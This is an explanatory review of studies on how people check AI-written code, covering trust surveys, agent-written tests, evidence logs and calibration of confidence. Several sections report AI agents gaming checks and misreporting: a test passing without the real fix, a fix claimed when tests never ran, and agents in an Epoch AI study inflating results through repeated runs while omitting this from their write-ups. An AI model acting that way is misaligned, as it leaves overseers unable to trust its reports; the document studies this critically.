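In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries the same questions about human-authored and AI-authored pull requests. Almost four in five had reviewed at least ten AI-authored pull requests. Before looking at the details, 64.9% trusted AI-authored code less than human-authored code, 24.3% trusted both equally and 10.9% trusted AI-authored code more. The gap was similar across experience levels.

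Respondents also wanted different evidence:

| | Human-authored | AI-authored |
|---|---|---|
| **What most often convinces them to approve** | | |
| Tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| They can reason through all the critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| An explanation from the person responsible | 15.9% | 8.8% |
| **What they do if they can't verify part of the change in time** | | |
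| Ask for specific evidence | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| Approve it and record the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Block it until someone resolves the uncertainty | 19.4% | 43.9% |

In reviews of AI-authored pull requests, 65.0% of reviewers said they run or inspect tests to verify complicated logic, compared with 52.1% for human-authored code. But they were less willing to treat passing tests as enough, and they gave higher priority to running the code themselves and lower priority to reading the description. One respondent wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code."

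They also wanted a person who could answer for the change. The expertise of whoever prompted the AI affected trust for 57.5% of them, and the AI tool's reputation did for 32.3%. For AI-authored pull requests, 29.3% named unclear ownership as a main reason to stop reviewing and ask for more information, twice the share who did so for human-authored ones. Among those who explained why AI-authored changes were harder to approve, the most common reason was that the AI might not know the project's history and unwritten rules.

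These answers describe what people think they do. Asking about both kinds of pull request side by side may also encourage respondents to exaggerate the contrast. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers judged proposed changes labelled as human or AI work. The label had no clear effect on which changes they accepted, but they accepted more incorrect ones when the code was complex.

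### Tests that share the agent's misreading

The reviewers had good reason to be wary of tests that came from the agent. Suppose the agent building the returns page takes "items" to mean units, as the system did in the original example. It writes a function that adds up quantities, and then a test for it:

```python
def test_november_returns():
    assert count_returned_items(orders, "2021-11") == 5
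```

The test passes, although the seller wanted 2. The agent could add tests for October, December, and months with no returns, and they would all pass for the same reason.

Suppose an agent completes 100 tasks, getting 80 right, misreading the request in ten and making a coding mistake in the other ten. Tests based on the agent's own reading of the request catch eight of the ten coding mistakes but none of the misreadings. Tests written by someone who understands the request catch eight of each.

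| | Agent's own tests | Independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs that pass | 80 | 80 |
| Programs with a coding mistake that pass | 2 | 2 |
| Programs based on a misreading that pass | 10 | 2 |
| Share of passing programs that are wrong | 12 of 92 (13%) | 4 of 84 (5%) |

Even if the agent wrote enough tests to catch all its coding mistakes, ten of the 90 passing programs would still be wrong. Passing the agent's tests is therefore useful evidence that a program has no coding mistakes, but not that the agent understood the task.

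In several industrial projects, Ullrich and colleagues saw agents rely on incorrect assumptions, and they warn that tests written by the same agent may repeat them. In one project, agents were translating more than a million lines of code from COBOL, an old business programming language, into Java, and the team could avoid this problem by comparing the new program's behaviour with the old one's. Most new features have no earlier version to compare with, so someone who knows what the feature is for has to supply the expected results.

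### When a passing test doesn't show that the code works

Tests that existed before the agent started can't share its misreading, but they can pass for the wrong reason. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, describes a case from Django, a framework for building websites. Programs often hold text back briefly and send it in batches, and a "flush" command sends the waiting text immediately. One part of Django ignored this command, and the agent's task was to fix that. In simplified form, the project's test did this:

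```python
out.write("Working...")
out.flush()
out.write("OK")
assert a_flush_happened
```

An agent based on a small Qwen model changed the code so that every write triggered a flush, but left the flush command itself broken. The test passed because its two writes triggered flushes. When Gao cleared the record of earlier flushes and called the command alone, nothing happened. The change also introduced errors with output objects that could write text but had no flush command.

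| Version | Project's test | Flush command works | Output without a flush command works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | Fails | No | Yes |
| Django's own fix | Passes | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen agent | Passes | No | No |
| Devstral agent | Passes | Yes | Yes |

Test results alone weren't enough to tell the Qwen agent's change from the correct ones, but a programmer could do so by reading the short diff, because the new flush was inside the function for writing text.

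In another case, an agent claimed to have fixed a bug although the tests had never started. Its change had broken a function that the testing software also needed. Reading the log would reveal this if the log distinguishes tests that passed from tests that didn't run.

Gao also gave two models records of completed checks and asked them to report the results. All 122 verdicts they delivered were correct, but 16 of those reports got other facts wrong, and another 11 claimed more than the check had covered. The models in Gao's experiments were small or older. The repair cases show that passing every test doesn't mean the job is done, but they don't show how often these problems occur.

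### Write-ups that overstate the result

Much stronger models have also given misleading accounts of their work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, describes a test in which two agents each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to invent a better way of training AI models. Epoch compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human invention's improvement after an adjustment for training speed, and Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

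Both agents nevertheless overstated how well their methods worked. They repeated almost identical training runs, whose scores vary by chance, and benefited from the lucky ones. If a useless method's scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will score about 1.5 points above the average, and a reader who sees only that score will think the method works.

Fable 5 mentioned the repeated runs only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention them at all. The transcripts of their work show that both models had recognised that the repeats would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The write-ups also described the new methods in detail without making clear that these methods did little or relied on existing work.

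The misleading parts of the write-ups were mostly omissions, which a reader can't find by checking each sentence, so Epoch's researchers had to check the results themselves. Two agents on one task are too few to show how common misleading write-ups are, and the task was more open-ended than an ordinary programming job usually is.

That isn't always possible for outsiders. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems. Developers had released the code for 83% of the systems, but had released the execution records or random seeds (the starting values that make a run repeatable) for only 38%.

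### Twice as many changes, but no larger share of reverts

If people check less and the agents' evidence is unreliable, more bad code should get through. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its output with AI. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

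Human review didn't keep up:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Even so, the share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, its author was also no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than a new feature. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because developers would probably have had to undo more changes if the agents had been introducing many obvious faults.

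A low revert rate is weak evidence that the code was correct. A revert happens only if someone notices a problem, traces it to a particular change and undoes that change instead of repairing it. If a returns page shows 5 instead of 2, for example, nobody will revert the change unless they know the right number. Reverts also miss code that works today but will be hard to maintain. And if fewer people read the code, they may notice fewer problems.

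The share of changes that are reverted can also fall while the number of reverts rises. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level, while all pull requests rose to 1.8 times. At those rates, a team that used to revert 20 of 1,000 changes would now revert 28 of 1,800. The share falls from 2% to about 1.6%, but the team has eight more reverts to deal with.

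The company's results also don't show that code is safe without review. Automated reviewers may have caught errors that people used to catch, human reviewers may never have caught many, or errors may be going unnoticed. He and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Do evidence logs help people catch errors?

Several researchers propose giving reviewers a better record of what the agent did. Ullrich and colleagues want tools to pick out the decisions most worth checking, such as an assumption with serious consequences and little support. Khan and K S built Soei, which treats everything an agent reports as a claim and looks in the log for independent proof.

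Their analysis shows that such proof is often missing. They estimate that in 23.4% of the episodes in which an agent edited code, no independent check, such as a test run, followed the last edit. The agents also marked 322 to-do items as complete after making edits, 186 of them (57.8%) without checking the work first. Some of that work was probably fine, since correcting a typo in a comment doesn't need a test. But a reviewer who knew which items lacked proof could start with those.

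Neither proposal comes with evidence that it helps people catch more errors. Khan and K S measured how much storage Soei's log needs, how fast software can verify it and whether it reveals tampering, but an intact log can still record a bad test. Ullrich and colleagues present their idea as a research question and ask when simpler checks would be enough. To answer it, someone would have to give reviewers a mixture of correct and faulty changes, with and without the log, then count false acceptances and false rejections and measure the time taken.

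The Epoch AI case shows that a detailed record can expose a misleading write-up, at least when experts study it. But the most revealing evidence was what the models wrote while working, and Soei leaves out such text to protect private information. Khan and K S had reason to be cautious, because 16 of the 45 sessions they analysed contained what looked like passwords or access keys.

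## When cheaper checking leads to better-calibrated trust

Evidence logs, live values, helper columns and tiny test databases are all meant to make checking easier, in the hope that people will check more and make better decisions. The argument is that people check when they expect it to be worth the effort, so evidence that reduces the effort should lead to more checking. More checking should then lead to fewer false acceptances, so that people's confidence comes to match whether the code is correct.

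Any of these steps could fail even if the earlier ones hold. Most experiments that test them used mazes, trivia or news articles instead of code, so their results apply to code only if the evidence works similarly there.

### When a check pays for itself

A check is worth doing when

```text
chance of error × chance the check finds it × loss > cost of the check
```

Suppose that 10% of an AI system's programs are wrong and that a user loses 60 minutes by using a wrong one. These numbers are invented. The user can check a program by reading the code or glancing at an intermediate table.

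| | Errors found | Expected saving | Cost | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the code | 60% | 0.10 × 0.60 × 60 = 3.6 minutes | 10 minutes | No |
| Glance at the table | 50% | 0.10 × 0.50 × 60 = 3 minutes | 2 minutes | Yes |

Reading the code finds more errors, but looking only at the table saves the user more time. If a wrong program wasted ten hours instead of one, reading the code would save 36 minutes and be well worth it. If the AI system improved until only 5% of its programs were wrong, even looking at the table would save just 1.5 minutes, too little to justify it. As models improve, people will therefore have good reason to stop checking unless checks become quicker or the stakes rise.

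The formula leaves out false alarms. If the table makes the user suspicious of one correct program in ten, and each suspicion takes 15 minutes to clear up, false alarms add an average of 0.90 × 0.10 × 15 = 1.35 minutes, which is more than the one minute gained. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) presents a fuller model that includes the effort of redoing the work after finding an error. It also accounts for deeper checks taking more effort, since obvious errors are easy to find but subtle ones may require an independent calculation or an expert.

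Skipping a check is reasonable when it would take more effort than it is worth, although this will sometimes mean accepting wrong code. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, therefore object to judging reliance only by its outcome, and prefer to ask whether the AI was more likely than the person to be right, given what the person could know. If an AI system is right 99.999% of the time and a person 60% of the time, an unsure person should take the AI's advice, even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. But a user who accepts a program without reading the code or looking at the table should still be only 90% confident that it is correct.

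### Mazes and the effort of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested whether people weigh effort against benefits in this way. Earlier experiments had mostly found that explanations didn't reduce over-reliance. The researchers suspected this was because checking the explanations had taken about as much work as doing the task.

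In five studies, 731 people recruited online had to identify which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit, usually with 80% accuracy, close to what people managed alone in pilot studies. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could find the error. Over-reliance was the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

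| Change | Size of maze | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Larger maze, suggestion only | 10 × 10 to 25 × 25 | Rose |
| Added a highlighted path | 10 × 10 | No clear change |
| Added a highlighted path | 25 × 25 | No clear change |
| Added a highlighted path | 50 × 50 | Fell |
| Highlighted path instead of written directions | 25 × 25 and 50 × 50 | Fell |
| Bonus of 50 cents instead of 1 cent per correct maze | 50 × 50 | Fell |

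The path saved people little work in small mazes, which are easy to solve without help, but a lot in the largest ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues had also expected it to help in the medium mazes, but they found no measurable benefit there.

The comparison with written directions is the most informative, because "left, up, right, up" contains the same information as a highlighted path. Participants had to trace the directions onto the maze step by step, and in an exploratory analysis the directions worked no better than no explanation.

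In another study, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion, though each faced only about three. The colour made checking easier, but it also practically marked the mistake.

The last study measured how much reward people would give up to avoid effort. Participants chose between a maze with an explanation and the same kind of maze without one, which paid a higher reward of 100 credits. They gave up about 17 more credits for an explanation in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for highlighted paths than for written directions. 100 credits were worth at most ten cents, but the preferences fit the cost model.

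These experiments are good evidence that effort and reward affect over-reliance, but weaker evidence about ordinary AI explanations, because every wrong suggestion came with a path that revealed the error. Vasconcelos and colleagues also tried to keep differences in trust from influencing the results, so the experiments can't show whether participants came to have more confidence in correct suggestions than in wrong ones.

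### Evidence that settles the question

Fok and Weld judge an explanation by whether it lets a person verify the AI's answer. An accurate account of how the AI reached its answer may not make that possible. They compiled 29 comparisons from earlier research and looked for cases where a person and an AI together did better than either alone.

The combination did better in the five comparisons where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, people did just as well with only the AI's answer and a confidence score, so the explanation may have added nothing.

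This pattern is striking, but the comparisons illustrate Fok and Weld's theory better than they test it. The results were already known when the two decided which explanations allowed verification, and one of the five successes is the maze research.

Two of their examples show the difference. In the first, an AI system gives Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace and highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that confirms it. Reading that sentence is enough to check the answer. In the second, a system classifies a film review as positive and highlights a line about the wonderful special effects. The line is real and may well have influenced the system, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. A person has to read the whole review to find that out, which is the work the AI was supposed to save.

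Evidence can also settle a question in only one direction. A path through a wall doesn't prove that no other path exists. In the bigram program, counts that include a tie can prove the code wrong, but correct results on a text without a tie don't prove it right. Intermediate outputs often have this limit, so they should count for more when they look wrong than when they look fine.

### Do people look when looking is easy?

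Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions and showed them answers from an AI system that was right half the time. Four of the answers came with links to web pages, which were mostly accurate and relevant, but 189 people never opened any of them.

When the AI's answer was wrong, opening a source seemed to help, though most people who did so still got the question wrong. They were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but didn't open any. Participants chose when to click, so some of this difference may come from the kind of person who clicks.

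People looked far more often in the experiment reported in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026). For each of eight news claims, 208 participants decided whether to use an AI system's verdict or do more research. Two short documents were one click away in the same window, and 64% of participants opened both for all eight claims. Only three people opened none.

Convenience probably explains part of the contrast with Kim and colleagues' findings, but the tasks also differed. Asking people to decide whether a verdict needs more research encourages them to look at the evidence.

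Warren and colleagues also found that people opened fewer documents when they saw a written explanation. Among people who saw only the verdict and a certainty score, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that also saw an explanation. Opening fewer documents had no detectable effect on how often people used wrong verdicts. Still, designers of a tool that offers both an explanation and a table can't assume that people will look at the table.

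Colleagues' habits may also affect how much people check. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) describes a simulation in which people copy colleagues who use AI output without checking it. Making checks easier didn't reduce the resulting losses, because the pressure to copy remained, but making other people's checking visible did reduce them. The simulation shows only what could happen under its assumptions, but a team lead who wants more checking might need to do more than provide a better viewer.

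Ferdowsi and colleagues attribute all six failures in the LEAP experiment to how much effort it takes to check a program by running it. This fits the argument that easier checking leads to better-calibrated trust, although their study was too small to rule out chance.

### Measuring whether confidence follows correctness

Statisticians call a forecaster calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. This definition works for people as well as models. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) applies it to code models, where 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence should be right.

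Suppose Dana, Eli and Fay each estimate how likely each of the same five programs is to be correct. Four of the programs are correct.

| | Dana | Eli | Fay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in each of the four right programs | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Confidence in the wrong program | 80% | 20% | 95% |
| Average confidence | 80% | 76% | 95% |
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.016 | 0.183 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right program and 0 for a wrong one. Eli's score is

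```text
(4 × (0.9 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)²) / 5 = 0.08 / 5 = 0.016
```

A lower score is better, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. Dana's confidence matches the success rate exactly, but Dana can't tell from it which program to fix. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) calls the missing ability to tell which answers are wrong, as opposed to how many, "discrimination".

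A simpler measure is the gap between someone's average confidence in correct code and in incorrect code. The gap is 70 percentage points for Eli and zero for Dana and Fay. Calibrated trust requires such a gap as well as sensible confidence levels, and the Brier score measures both.

Asking people how confident they are in their decision about a program is different from asking how confident they are in the program. Someone who rejects a program and is 90% sure of that decision gives the code only a 10% chance of being right. Kim and colleagues asked people how confident they were in their own final answers. With sources but no explanation, average confidence was 5.50 out of 7 when the AI was right and 5.43 when it was wrong. Almost a third of the people who received a wrong answer rejected it and were right to feel confident, so the similar averages don't show that people failed to tell right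 answers from wrong ones. To measure calibration, a researcher has to match each rating with the decision it belongs to.

Average trust can't replace this, because it leaves out which programs were right. Fay would score best on average trust. Satisfaction and perceived ease have the same weakness. Analysts in Kazemitabaar and colleagues' study found checking easier in smaller steps but didn't clearly catch more errors, and SQLucid's extra features raised confidence while accuracy barely changed. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* found that confidence was about the same for correct and incorrect assertions.

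Confidence may also have little to do with how much checking someone did. In the survey for *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, researchers' confidence in their evaluation of the code was unrelated to the number of different checks they mentioned (r = .05). It was more closely related to their confidence in the AI tool (r = .33) and in their own ability to do the task without it (r = .30). The number of checks is a crude measure, since one thorough check can be better than three quick ones. But if checking were the main source of confidence, the two would probably show some relationship.

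### When easy evidence raises confidence without raising accuracy

The main objection to the argument is that evidence can be easy to read but useless for finding errors. People who read it may feel they have checked the code and become more confident in it, whether or not it is correct. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), in a review of research on AI advice, draws this distinction between sources, which make an answer easier to verify, and explanations, which may only make it feel complete.

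In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of evidence that take little effort to check. Their 162 participants checked facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about wildlife conservation, such as the location of a study or its main finding. On average, 30% of the facts were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and the third had an explanation written by a language model.

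Irons and colleagues report overall accuracy and how often people accepted an answer. These figures and the 30% error rate are enough to estimate how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
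| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Accepted answers that were right (calculated) | 89% | 91% | 79% |
| Confidence in own judgements, out of 5 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Trust in the AI, out of 7 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

Both shortcuts saved time, and neither significantly changed confidence or overall accuracy. But people shown the explanation accepted about three times as many wrong answers as people shown the paragraphs. They also trusted the AI most, although they saw no better answers than the other groups did. Comparing only speed, confidence and trust would have favored the explanation.

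Skipping the evidence can't explain this, because the researchers excluded articles on which people had opened too little of it. The explanation group read the evidence and was still misled. The language model was instructed to justify whatever answer it received, though it sometimes argued against a wrong one. A model instructed to look for mistakes might have done less harm.

However, people who saw the paragraphs rejected about 16% of the right answers, compared with 9% for those who saw the full article, perhaps because the relevant sentence was sometimes missing. For answers that summarised several parts of an article, people were most accurate when they saw the full text.

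So the objection is correct about some cheap evidence, but it doesn't apply to all of it. What matters is whether the evidence looks different when the code is wrong. Take the program with a 90% chance of being right, and suppose the intermediate table reveals half of all errors and never causes a false alarm. If the table looks fine, the chance that the program is right rises to

```text
0.90 / (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.50) ≈ 0.95
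```

An explanation that sounds equally convincing for right and wrong programs leaves the chance that the program is correct at 90%. A user who feels 95% sure after reading it has become worse calibrated. In the cost model, reading the explanation has no chance of finding an error, so it isn't worth even ten seconds.

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, turn this idea into a measure. They sort answers into four groups by whether the answer is right and whether a reader would judge it correctly without the justification. For each group, they work out how often readers judge correctly with the justification, then average the four rates. A reader who accepts everything scores 0.5, no better than guessing, however accurate the AI system is.

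When 19 students judged answers to maths problems, they were right 83.6% of the time without the AI's justification and 80.9% with it. The drop is small, but the justifications showed no sign of helping. For larger comparisons, Zhu and colleagues used AI models as readers, whose judgements agreed moderately well with the students'. More accurate models tended to write justifications that were less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to recognise.

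Rewriting the justifications in a different style didn't help, and neither did adding words that expressed the model's confidence. But in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the explanation's wording matched the model's confidence.

Zhu and colleagues had more success when they added information that the original justification lacked. For factual questions, the information came from an outside fact-check. For maths problems, a model compared its solution with several others it had produced and rewrote the justification to reflect any inconsistencies. Distinguishing inputs do something similar for code.
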